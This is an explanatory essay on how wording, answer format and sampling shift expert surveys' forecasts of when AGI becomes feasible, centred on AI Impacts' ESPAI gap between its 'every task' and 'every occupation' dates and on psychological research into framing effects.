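# How question wording and sampling shape expert surveys on when AGI is feasible

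## What the surveys are and what they ask

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual or economic tasks. Nobody knows when it will become possible, and one common way to estimate the date is to ask AI researchers. Such surveys go back to at least 2009. They differ in their respondents and their definitions of AGI, and the press and policy analysts tend to quote each survey's result as a single year.

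In the best-known of these surveys, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, collected predictions in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed report by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), reports a combined forecast of a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A separate, randomly chosen group of respondents answered about every occupation instead of every task, and their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

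The two dates are hard to reconcile because the survey's date for the full automation of jobs is 69 years later than its date for tasks. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they ought to be able to do every job too.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first survey went to everyone who had published in 2015 at NeurIPS (then called NIPS) or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) explained that they surveyed experts because governments need some idea of when advances will come to adapt policy in time, and expert predictions add to the evidence from trends in hardware and performance.

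The 2022 edition drew on the same two conferences and had 738 respondents. For 2023, AI Impacts added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR, and wrote individually to about 20,000 authors. AI Impacts published the results of the fourth edition, which had 1,580 respondents, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but many commentators still use the 2023 figures. As late as April 2026, the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treated the 2023 edition as the most recent large expert survey.

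People often quote ESPAI because it is large, it goes to named authors rather than a hand-picked panel, and its questions have stayed almost identical since 2016, so a change in the dates is some evidence of a change in opinion. It also reached a wide audience early. Grace notes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the first edition was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. TIME's 2024 profile *Katja Grace* credited the survey with giving the public some sense of what AI researchers think.

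Grace argues that policymakers deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology already rely on guesses about the future, and that where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding. Grace still describes the forecasts as rough estimates and does not recommend acting on the exact numbers. The 2025 report similarly cautions that its respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting.

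Two other surveys are relevant to the same question. AAAI, the scientific society that runs the conference of the same name, included a survey in its presidential panel's report on AI research (AAAI, 2025). The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong records. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers LEAP's April and May 2026 wave.

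### Every task, every occupation

AI Impacts' questionnaire, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), gives the full wording of the two ESPAI questions. The question about tasks concerns "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to leave out any aspect of a task in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted onto a jury, and to assume that human science continues without major negative disruption. The definition ends with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

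The question about occupations concerns "full automation of labor" (FAOL). An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, with the same exception for jury-like cases and the same instruction about feasibility. Respondents first estimated when this would be true of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, with a second reminder to consider feasibility, and gave dates for that one too. They answered the main question last, estimating when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

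Read literally, FAOL is if anything the easier milestone, because the last clause of its definition requires only that suitable machines *could be built*, while HLMI requires machines that exist and can do every task. The only condition that would make HLMI easier by comparison is the assumption of undisturbed science, which AI Impacts attached to HLMI alone.

Both milestones are stricter than most people's idea of AGI. The 2016 team adapted its definition from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who asked about a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The ESPAI definition changed "most" to "every", replaced "as well as" with "better", and added a cost requirement. Grace and Salvatier's team noted that, other things equal, surveys with the looser definition should give earlier dates.

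### Feasibility and adoption

Suppose that in 2035 a company has software that does everything a payroll clerk does, better and for less than the clerk's wage, but most employers keep their clerks until 2050 because of contracts, regulation or habit. Both ESPAI questions ask for the date the occupation becomes automatable, which is 2035. The delay until 2050 reflects slow adoption, which depends on employers, customers and law as much as on the technology.

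Feasibility in this sense depends on price as well as ability, so a machine that does a clerk's work perfectly at ten times the clerk's wage does not qualify. ESPAI also asks about narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. For these it uses a more concrete test, counting a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in under a year, whether or not any lab would choose to.

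ESPAI's question about full automation of labor tells respondents to ignore deployment, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes full automation as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". Under that reading, researchers would expect machines capable of the work around 2047 and their spread through the economy by 2116, which would leave little of the gap between the two dates to explain. A policymaker who trusted this reading would plan for a seven-decade delay between invention and use that ESPAI never asked anyone to estimate.

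Some respondents may have made the same mistake. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) list it among the possible causes of the gap, based on their experience testing the questions. They do not claim to know how common it was.

The gap also appears in years other than 2023. The years below, from the 2025 report by Grace and colleagues, are when the combined forecast reached 50%.

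| Edition | Respondents | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for occupations moved 28 years later. This would be odd if respondents treated the two as the same event. But the occupation question went to fewer people (774 in 2023, against 1,714 for tasks), so its date is probably noisier.

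### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts turn these into a cumulative probability curve, which shows the chance that the milestone has been reached by each future year. The curve cannot fall, since a milestone once reached stays reached. The years 2047 and 2116 come from such curves, so no respondent had to write down either one.

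Take an invented respondent, Maria, who answers in 2023. She receives what AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities question, which names three probabilities and asks for the number of years until each applies. She gives a 10% chance of HLMI within 10 years, 50% within 25 years and 90% within 50 years. That makes three points on a graph, and the analysts need a line through them. They use the gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves that start at zero and climb towards 100%, and adjust its two parameters, shape and scale, until the curve passes as close as possible to the points. For Maria a shape of 3 and a scale of 9.35 years do very well. With that shape the chance of HLMI within *t* years is

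P(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*x*) · (1 + *x* + *x*²/2), where *x* = *t*/9.35.

This comes to 9% at 10 years, 50% at 25 and 90% at 50, within a percentage point of everything she said.

The curve also implies probabilities that Maria never gave, such as 36% after 20 years and 80% after 40. Half of ESPAI's respondents get the fixed-years question, which names the years (10, 20 and 40 from now for HLMI) and asks for the probabilities. If Maria had been in that half and had a settled opinion, she should have answered roughly 9%, 36% and 80%, and the analysts would have drawn the same curve.

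AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines the aggregate forecast as the year-by-year average of all the individual curves. The headline date is the year in which this average crosses 50%. A headline date of 2047 therefore means that the probabilities researchers assign to HLMI by that year average 50%, not that half of the researchers expect HLMI by then. The average could be 50% with nearly everyone close to 50% or with two camps near 0% and 100%.

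The gamma curve is least reliable beyond the years respondents were asked about. People who got the fixed-years version of the occupation question gave probabilities only for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, but 2116 was 93 years away. For those respondents, the forecast for the second half of that period comes from the shape of the curve.

### What can move the date

The procedure leaves four places where a headline year can shift without any new fact about AI.

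Wording is the most troubling influence on the answers because it ought not to matter. Psychologists call it a framing effect when people answer differently to two wordings that are meant to ask the same thing. In 2023, for example, the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away among respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away among those who were given years and asked for probabilities.

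Changing the definition of AGI should change the answer. A survey that asks about most professions and one that asks about every task are asking about different events, so their dates can differ without conflicting. Quoting both as "the date for AGI" hides this difference.

Survey results also depend on who answers. In the 2016 edition, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, and those from North America within 74, so a survey with a different mix of the two would have reported a different year. Analysts also make choices, such as which family of curves to fit and whether to average the curves or take a median. In *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Tom Adamczewski applied a revised method to the same 2023 answers and published the code so that others could try their own methods.

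Two of these explanations probably account for little of the gap between 2047 and 2116. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups is an unlikely cause. It also combined both sets of answers by the same procedure, although the reliance on extrapolation for 2116 may have widened the gap. That leaves wording and definition, and choosing between them depends on what respondents had in mind. Grace and colleagues say in the 2025 report that they do not know what accounts for the gap, and that it would be a framing effect to the extent that the two questions refer to the same event. If it is a framing effect, researchers have no stable date to report, and 2047 represents their view no better than 2116. If respondents instead pictured two different events, both years could be sincere answers, and anyone quoting one would have to say which event it refers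 to.

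## Random-assignment tests of wording inside AI surveys

An experiment can settle part of the dispute over 2047 and 2116, because a survey team can vary a question's wording while drawing respondents from a single pool. AI Impacts built several such experiments into ESPAI, and they are the most direct evidence of how much wording affects AI forecasts.

### What random assignment can show

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the two conferences that the first ESPAI had covered, but reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI. Their median respondent gave a 2% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect on humanity. The ESPAI median was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. The difference could come from the wording, the year or who replied, and we cannot tell which from the two sets of answers. AI Impacts therefore regards much of the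 2019 data as not directly comparable with its own.

Random assignment rules out other explanations for a difference in answers. If a computer randomly assigns each of 2,000 researchers one of two wordings, the two groups will contain about the same number of optimists, professors, industry engineers and graduates of Asian universities. They will also be similar in traits that nobody measured. Both groups answer in the same weeks, after the same news. If their answers differ by a wide margin, the wording is responsible.

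Chance still produces small differences between groups. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the averages of two groups of 1,000 people will typically differ by a little over one point by chance. A 20-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

Because each ESPAI respondent sees only one wording, the experiment can show that two wordings draw different answers from a group, but not that any one person holds contradictory views. It measures only the combined effect of all the differences between the two versions, and it cannot show which version produces better forecasts.

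Random assignment also works less well if more people drop out of one version than the other, because the remaining groups no longer match. There was little room for this in the 2023 ESPAI, where on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Grace and colleagues did discard some nonsensical answers, such as probabilities that fell as the years went by, which 196 participants gave at least once.

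### Naming the years or naming the probabilities

ESPAI's cleanest wording test compares the fixed-years question, in which respondents are given numbers of years and supply probabilities, with the fixed-probabilities question, in which they are given probabilities and supply numbers of years. Each respondent was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to one format for the whole survey. Both groups saw the same definition of HLMI and the same instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed, so only the format differed.

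In their paper on the 2016 edition, Grace and colleagues called the two formats "logically equivalent", since each asks for three points on the same curve, but respondents answered them differently. The difference appeared in every question about dates and in the earlier pilot studies. In a regression on the 2016 answers that controlled for region, gender, seniority and citations, people shown probabilities gave timelines about 29% shorter than people shown years. The estimate was barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.044).

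By 2023 there was no such doubt. The fixed-years format doubled the wait for an even chance of HLMI, from 17 years to 34.

Both of those figures come from fitted curves, but the raw answers show the same pattern. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tabulated the raw answers from the 2023 edition. The median answers of the fixed-probabilities group put a 10% chance of HLMI at 5 years, 50% at 20 years and 90% at 50 years. In the fixed-years group, the median chance was 10% at 10 years, 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years. The fixed-years group therefore took twice as long to reach both a 10% and a 50% chance.

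ESPAI's question about retail salespeople suggests that people's answers are no steadier for a familiar job than for an abstract milestone like HLMI. In Adamczewski's plot of those answers, the median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance that the job would be automatable by 2043, while about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group named 2043 or an earlier year for a 50% chance. The two groups barely overlapped at later dates. The median fixed-years answer for 2073 was 90%, while 85% of the fixed-probabilities group gave a much earlier year for a 90% chance.

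*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey that used the same pair of formats on another subject, the possibility that AI systems have experiences. AI researchers and members of the public gave their own beliefs and guessed how other people would answer. AI researchers who were asked for a probability guessed, on average, that their colleagues would say 44%, and the median guess was 50%. Those who were asked for a year gave a mean of 2074 and a median between 2049 and 2050. The answers are distributed very differently because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a year has no upper limit, so a few people who name a remote century can pull the mean far above the typical answer.

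The comparison between groups depended less on the question format than the estimates themselves did. In both formats, AI researchers guessed that the public would expect machine experience sooner, or think it more likely, than researchers would. Comparisons over time in ESPAI were similarly robust. Even the later of the two 2023 dates for HLMI, 34 years ahead, is closer than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, and the shift between those editions was statistically clear among people who had the fixed-probabilities format in both years. ESPAI can therefore show whether researchers' expectations moved between 2022 and 2023, but it gives the date itself only as a range spanning a factor of two.

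Nobody has shown which format gives more accurate forecasts, so it is reasonable that Grace and colleagues give the two equal weight. But this makes the published date of 2047 a compromise between the two groups' answers, and neither group gave that date.

### Every task against every occupation

The other large wording effect in ESPAI is the gap between HLMI and FAOL, whose even-odds dates in 2023 were 24 and 93 years away. The 2023 survey had 1,714 answers about tasks (HLMI) and 774 about occupations (FAOL). The earlier editions had fewer (259 and 97 in 2016, 461 and 202 in 2022) but also showed a gap of more than sixty years in the same direction, which chance could not plausibly produce three times.

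The gap in calendar years is much smaller at lower probabilities. The combined 2023 forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037, ten years apart. The ratio changes little, however. FAOL was about three and a half times as far away as HLMI at the 10% level and almost four times at the 50% level, and the 2022 ratios are close to four at both levels. If respondents expected machines to master whole jobs a fixed interval after mastering tasks, say twenty years, the gap in years would be the same at every probability. The pattern looks more as if the occupation question stretched the entire timescale.

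Each person received one question and one format, so the two experiments overlap. To show their combined effect on the raw answers, the table gives the median chance that 2023 respondents assigned to the milestone being feasible by 2043.

| Milestone feasible by 2043 | Respondents given years (fixed-years) | Respondents given probabilities (fixed-probabilities) |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 30% | 50% |
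| FAOL (every occupation) | 2% | under 10% |

The fixed-years column shows the probabilities people typed for "20 years". The other column is converted from the fixed-probabilities group's median dates. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years ahead (2043). The median date for a 10% chance of FAOL was 40 years ahead (2063), so the chance by 2043 must be below 10%. Medians are more sensible than means here because some people answered that a milestone would never arrive, and Grace and colleagues entered those answers as 100 million years. In the fixed-probabilities group, the *mean* wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, which three or four such answers are enough to produce.

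All four cells report answers that AI researchers from the same pool gave in the same month about what is arguably a single event. Depending on how the question was asked, their estimated chance of full automation by 2043 could be 2% or 50%.

The choice of milestone affects the answers more than the choice of format. Within the fixed-years group, moving from tasks (HLMI) to occupations (FAOL) cuts the median probability from 30% to 2% and the mean from 35% to 12%. With roughly 850 people answering about tasks in that format and fewer than 400 about occupations, random variation would account for a difference of perhaps two points. The format effect looks weaker for occupations. The fixed-probabilities group reached a 10% chance of FAOL at 40 years and the fixed-years group at 50, while the two groups' figures for HLMI differed by a factor of two.

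Wording shifts the whole distribution of answers, but individual answers still vary widely under every wording. In the fixed-years group, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75% for the chance of HLMI by 2043, and from zero to 30% for FAOL. These ranges overlap, so many people who were asked about occupations gave higher probabilities than many who were asked about tasks.

When articles quote a date from the survey, they usually give only the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cite the 2023 results and found seven that quoted a date for either milestone. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both, and none gave only the date for occupations. The sample is small, but the imbalance is large, and nothing in the survey justifies preferring one date.

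ESPAI also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, which gives a third way to estimate a date. Someone who has worked on speech recognition for 5 years and thinks the field covered a fifth of the distance in that time would need another 20 years at the same pace. Grace and colleagues report that the median projection of this kind was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. The agreement is only limited evidence for the earlier date, because one area of AI should reach human level before every task does, so a projection of 19 years is compatible with almost any later date for the rest. The calculation also ignores acceleration, which most respondents said they had seen.

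### Why the gap is not the effect of one word

The experiment does not show that writing "occupation" in place of "task" caused the HLMI–FAOL result, because the two blocks of questions differ in several other ways.

Only the task group was told to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Only the occupation group began by estimating when particular jobs would be automated. The survey named four of these jobs, and respondents chose a fifth that they thought likely to be among the last. The fixed-years format also used different years for the two groups, with a furthest horizon of 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL. This difference began as a mistake in an earlier edition, and the team kept it so that results would stay comparable.

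Random assignment therefore shows that the occupation block as a whole produces later dates. To find out which part is responsible, one has to check each explanation that Grace and colleagues offer against the other answers.

Expected disruption to science is a poor candidate for the main cause of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Respondents might expect a war or some other catastrophe to set research back, and the HLMI group was told to ignore this possibility while the FAOL group was free to include it. If this difference explained the whole gap, the chance of FAOL by 2043 would equal the chance of HLMI by 2043 multiplied by the chance that science escapes disruption until then. To get from 30% for HLMI to 2% for FAOL, respondents would have to think that science had only a 7% chance of escaping. Medians from different groups do not multiply exactly, but no reasonable correction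 would make it plausible that typical AI researchers were 93% sure of a research-stopping disaster within twenty years.

Someone who has just spent several minutes imagining how a machine would replace a surgeon may be more alert to obstacles than someone who reads the phrase "every task" without that preparation. Respondents most often named computer and mathematical work as likely to be automated last (91 answers), ahead of the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49) and the arts, entertainment and media (39). Many of these AI researchers were thinking about work close to their own just before they estimated when everything would be automated.

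The examples cannot fully explain the inconsistency, because the date for one of them, AI researcher, was already too late. In 2016, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave a 50% chance of automating AI researchers within 109 years, and those with degrees from North America within 124 years. The same two groups put HLMI 30 and 74 years away. If machines can do every task in 30 years, they can do every task that an AI researcher does by then. So the inconsistency appeared before respondents reached the question about full automation, and it concerned a job they held themselves.

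People may picture "tasks" as things done at a computer and "occupations" as including work with the hands. This would explain a long delay between automating the two if robotics lags far behind software. Yet the 2023 respondents did not seem to regard physical skill as a century-long obstacle. They gave a 50% chance that AI could install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years, and that it could fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee within ten. The five most common categories of last occupation to be automated did not include manual trades, although one of them, healthcare, includes surgeons.

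Some respondents may have estimated when machines would spread through the economy, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Adamczewski found that the probabilities implied for 2080 and 2100 by the FAOL answers fell into two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty, while the HLMI answers showed no such split. Such a split would be expected if some respondents estimated when the machines would be invented and others when they would be used everywhere. But it would also appear if some researchers doubt that machines will ever do every job, so it is only a hint that respondents read the question differently.

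Respondents may think a job includes work that falls between its tasks, such as deciding which research question deserves a paper or taking responsibility when the paper turns out to be wrong. They may take a task to be narrow and well specified, such as writing a paper on a given question. Grace and colleagues concede that the relation between the two words "is debatable", and their 2025 report adds that participants may see the two milestones as less closely connected than the team does. The AI-researcher result fits this reading well. In 2023, respondents gave even odds that within 19 years AI could carry out a machine-learning study and write it up to the standard of a leading conference. Respondents in 2016 had put the researcher's whole job several times further off, though the comparison is loose because the surveys were done in different years.

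The last two explanations fit the other answers best. If people took the occupation question to be about adoption, they misunderstood it, and 2116 is not evidence about feasibility. If they instead think a job is more than its tasks, the task question may have led them to leave something out, and 2047 is too early a date for machines that can replace workers.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

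To separate the effects of wording and question order, a survey could vary three easily changed features independently: whether the main question asks about tasks or occupations, whether respondents are told to assume that science continues undisturbed, and whether questions about particular jobs come before or after the main question. This gives eight versions, and a computer would assign each respondent to one at random.

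This eight-version design, which statisticians call factorial, uses the sample efficiently. ESPAI had 2,488 answers to the two questions in 2023, or about 311 per version. To measure the effect of the science instruction, the analyst compares everyone who read it with everyone who did not, about 1,244 people on each side, and the other ingredients balance out. The comparisons of words and of question order use the same 2,488 people. The design would also show whether ingredients work only in combination, for example whether the warm-up questions delay the date for occupations but do not change it for tasks.

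If the word alone moved the date by sixty years while the instruction and the order had almost no effect, that would rule out the disruption and example explanations, leaving those about what people understand by the words.

Testing each of these explanations requires a different change to the survey. For adoption, the team could ask side by side when machines could do every occupation and when employers will mostly have switched to them. If respondents had been including adoption in their answers, the feasibility date should move earlier, towards the HLMI date. For physical work, the team could add a sentence to both questions stating that manual work counts. If people had been leaving it out of "tasks", the HLMI date should move later.

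If respondents think of jobs as more than tasks, neither change would close the gap. The team could then ask the same people both questions in random order and invite them to explain any difference. Researchers who defend two dates far apart have a separate opinion on each question, while those who hurry to make their answers match when they see the questions together probably never had a settled date for either.

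### Wordings that changed little

In 2023 the ESPAI team asked about half of 1,329 respondents its old question on whether society should give AI safety research more or less priority. The others got the same question with one extra example of such research, on finding and reducing bias in AI models. The extra example made no detectable difference, although the team might have expected it to attract people who care about fairness and are wary of talk of catastrophe. The two groups' answers differed by 0.03 standard deviations (p = 0.56), and the team pooled them.

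This was a mild test. The new version kept all four existing examples, and respondents chose from five options running from "much less" to "much more". Someone who thinks safety research deserves more attention has an obvious answer under either wording, whereas respondents must turn a vague feeling into a number to answer the questions about dates.

Questions about human extinction require a number, and three versions of one such question gave fairly similar results. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the time limit. Each respondent who got such a question saw one version.

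| Cause and time limit (2023) | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The medians of 5% and 10% are close compared with the HLMI–FAOL gap, but their order is logically inconsistent. Extinction caused by people losing control of an AI system is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so the outcome in the second version cannot be more probable than the outcome in the first.

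The same reversal also occurred in 2022, again with medians of 5% and 10%. AI Impacts said then that the cause might be noise, since each question went to a different random subset of respondents, or the known tendency to judge a vivid, specific story more likely than the general case that contains it. Grace and colleagues list only about 150 answers to each question in 2022. The 2023 groups were four to nine times larger. The gap between their means, a little over three points, is more than twice what chance would normally produce, so noise is now the weaker explanation.

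Limiting the question to 100 years, by contrast, lowered the mean by about two points and did not change the median. The effect could have been larger, because some respondents must think that an AI catastrophe could come more than a century from now, especially in a sample where many people expected full automation only after 2100.

Answers to a fixed wording can also be very stable over time. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, ESPAI asked how likely it was that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and within thirty years. The medians were 20% and 80% in all three surveys, even though different people answered and the technology had changed enormously. This stability is reassuring about the sampling, but it does not rule out wording effects, because the HLMI–FAOL gap has been stable too.

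### Percentages against odds

The largest wording effect in this literature comes from a survey of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it alongside the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which specialists and superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting contests) estimated the chances of various catastrophes. Some of the college graduates surveyed gave the risk from AI as a percentage. Others gave it as odds of "1 in X" and saw examples of the odds of other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues say the second group's estimates were lower by nearly six orders of magnitude. The forum essay *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) puts the factor at 750,000.

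Dividing 5% by 750,000 gives 1 in 15 million. Someone who believed the 5% figure might want governments to drop everything else, but could reasonably ignore the subject if they believed the lower one.

As with HLMI and FAOL, more than one thing changed, in this case the answer format and the presence of examples. The odds format makes tiny probabilities easier to write, since "1 in 10 million" becomes "0.00001%" as a percentage. The examples show respondents which numbers go with which kinds of event. A design with four groups, one for each combination of format (odds or percentage) and examples (with or without), would show how much each change contributes.

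Grace and colleagues suspect that AI researchers' answers would shift less easily, for two reasons. Their respondents have quantitative training, which should make them more comfortable with both ways of writing a probability. Respondents who had thought more about the risks of AI also tended to give higher numbers. In 2023, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 9% among those who had thought about the question a lot and 5% among those who had thought about it little. If reflection raises estimates, they argue, a few examples of rare events are unlikely to lower them sharply.

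The first reason is persuasive within limits, and a specialist who already holds a view also has less need to improvise a number. The second is weaker because people who worry about AI also think about it more. The higher numbers may therefore reflect who chooses to think about AI rather than the effect of thinking about it, a possibility Grace and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. ESPAI's three extinction questions all asked for a probability, never odds, so the claim that researchers would resist remains a sensible guess.

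Even a much weaker effect among specialists would matter. In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. People have made much of this eightfold difference. If switching from percentages to odds changed specialists' answers by only a thousandth of the factor it changed the public's, their answers would still shift by a factor of 750, far more than the difference between the two groups.

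In AGI forecasts, asking for percentages instead of odds is riskier when the probabilities are small. The two formats are about equally easy to use for a 30% or 50% chance of HLMI by some date. But on the occupation question, the fixed-years group's median chance of FAOL was zero at 10 years, 2% at 20 years and 10% at 50 years. A typed zero might mean 1 in 200 or 1 in a million, and the answer doesn't show which. These small numbers are all that half of the occupation respondents contributed to the 2116 date for FAOL.

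## What psychology and survey research say about wording effects

Doctors, students and professional analysts, like AI researchers, give different answers to two versions of the same question. Psychologists have deliberately produced such differences for decades and have proposed several mechanisms behind them. Each mechanism implies that answers should move in a particular direction, and sometimes by roughly how much, so we can check it against the ESPAI gaps between tasks and occupations and between the two answer formats.

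### Naming the ways automation could fail

In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. "Death from an accident" covers the same cases as "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", but people usually judge the longer description more likely. Tversky and Koehler call listing the components of an event "unpacking". Unpacking an event raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it.

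Doctors also give a set of possibilities more total probability when more of them are listed separately. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them, chosen at random, gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half saw the same list with appendicitis and two more diagnoses added. The patient had only one condition, so the probability of "none of the above" on the short list should equal the combined probability of the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" on the long list. The average was 50% for the short list and 69% for the long one. The probability given to gastroenteritis was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

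Forgetting cannot explain the results of a second experiment, with 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv, though some of the Stanford doctors may have forgotten appendicitis. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes for a heart attack patient: dying in hospital, dying within a year of leaving it, living between one and ten years, or living longer than ten. The average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. The physicians knew that the other outcomes existed, but they paid more attention to the one in the question. The excess disappeared when there were only two possible outcomes. Medical students gave the patient a 78% chance of surviving the hospital stay, and a separate group gave a 21% chance of dying during it.

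Full automation of labor would not be feasible by 2043 if even one occupation, such as surgery or AI research, could not yet be automated. The HLMI question doesn't mention these possibilities, but the FAOL block brings up some of them in its warm-up questions about particular jobs. According to support theory, people judge an outcome less likely when the ways it could fail are spelled out. Respondents should therefore give full automation a lower probability than HLMI, and they do.

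The size of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL answers is harder to explain by unpacking. In the Stanford experiment, unpacking raised the odds of "something else" from even to about 2.2 to 1. In the 2023 ESPAI, the fixed-years group's median chance of HLMI by 2043 was 30%, or odds of 2.3 to 1 against. Multiplying those odds by 2.2 gives about 5 to 1 against, a 16% chance. The median for FAOL was 2%, or 49 to 1 against, so the effect would have to be applied almost four times to reach it. The averages fit better. An average of 35% for HLMI would drop to about 20%, and the occupation group's average was 12%. Unpacking could then account for perhaps two thirds of the difference in average answers, but not for the typical respondent's near-zero answer. This calculation is only a rough guide because its effect size comes from a single medical case. ESPAI cannot provide a better number because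 everyone in the occupation group saw the jobs first.

Support theory implies that probability judgments of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, as the medical students' did. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below that. This matters for AI surveys because every question about a date has two outcomes, reached or not reached. A survey team could easily test whether the answers add up to 100% by asking some respondents for the chance that HLMI will *not* be feasible by 2043.

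Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking to doctors as a way to curb overconfidence, so its effect on the 2116 date is not necessarily a bias. By their advice, the occupation block is better practice than the bare HLMI question because it makes people consider hard cases before they answer. But they also advise comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail, and the occupation block spells out only the obstacles. A balanced version would also mention ways automation could come early, such as AI systems that speed up AI research or a steep fall in the price of robots.

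### Asking for a range and asking for a probability

You can measure how sure someone is about a number by asking for a range that they are, say, 75% sure contains it, or by giving them a range and asking how likely it is to contain it. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, compared the two methods with 40 students. Twenty produced ranges for the populations of countries, and the other twenty judged the probability that each of those same ranges was correct. The second group was overconfident by about 10 percentage points, and the first by significantly more. When the second group then produced their own ranges, they became about as overconfident as the first.

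Hansson and colleagues explain this without assuming biased reasoning. Asked about Burma's population, a student might recall the populations of four other Asian countries. If one of the four falls within a given range, the student estimates a 25% chance that Burma's does too, and such estimates are close to right on average. A student asked to produce a range treats the spread of the four populations as the spread for all Asian countries. But four examples usually miss the extremes, and their middle may differ from the true middle. In a simulation of this process, ranges meant to contain the true value 50% of the time contained it 34% of the time.

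ESPAI's fixed-probabilities question is like asking people to produce a range, because respondents supply the dates for 10% and 90%. The fixed-years question is like asking them to judge a range they are given. If the gap between the two groups' answers arose because people rely on small samples from memory, the fixed-probabilities group would give curves that are too narrow, with the 10% date too late, the 90% date too early and the 50% date about right.

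The raw 2023 answers for HLMI do not fit this pattern. If the fixed-probabilities format had narrowed the curve, that group's date for a 10% chance should have been later than the fixed-years group's. Instead, its dates for a 10% and a 50% chance were both half as far away. The format seems to have shifted the lower half of the curve earlier without narrowing it. The top end may still have narrowed, but we can't tell because the fixed-years group was not asked about a year late enough to reveal when they would have reached 90%.

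How people produce a range also affects how accurate it is. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) summarizes a 2004 experiment by Soll and Klayman in which people gave either a single 80% range or two separate bounds, each with 90% confidence. Both methods should produce ranges that contain the true answer 80% of the time, but the single ranges did so 39% of the time and the separately built ones 57%. ESPAI asks for each date separately, so its respondents are probably closer to 57%, which is still well short of 80%.

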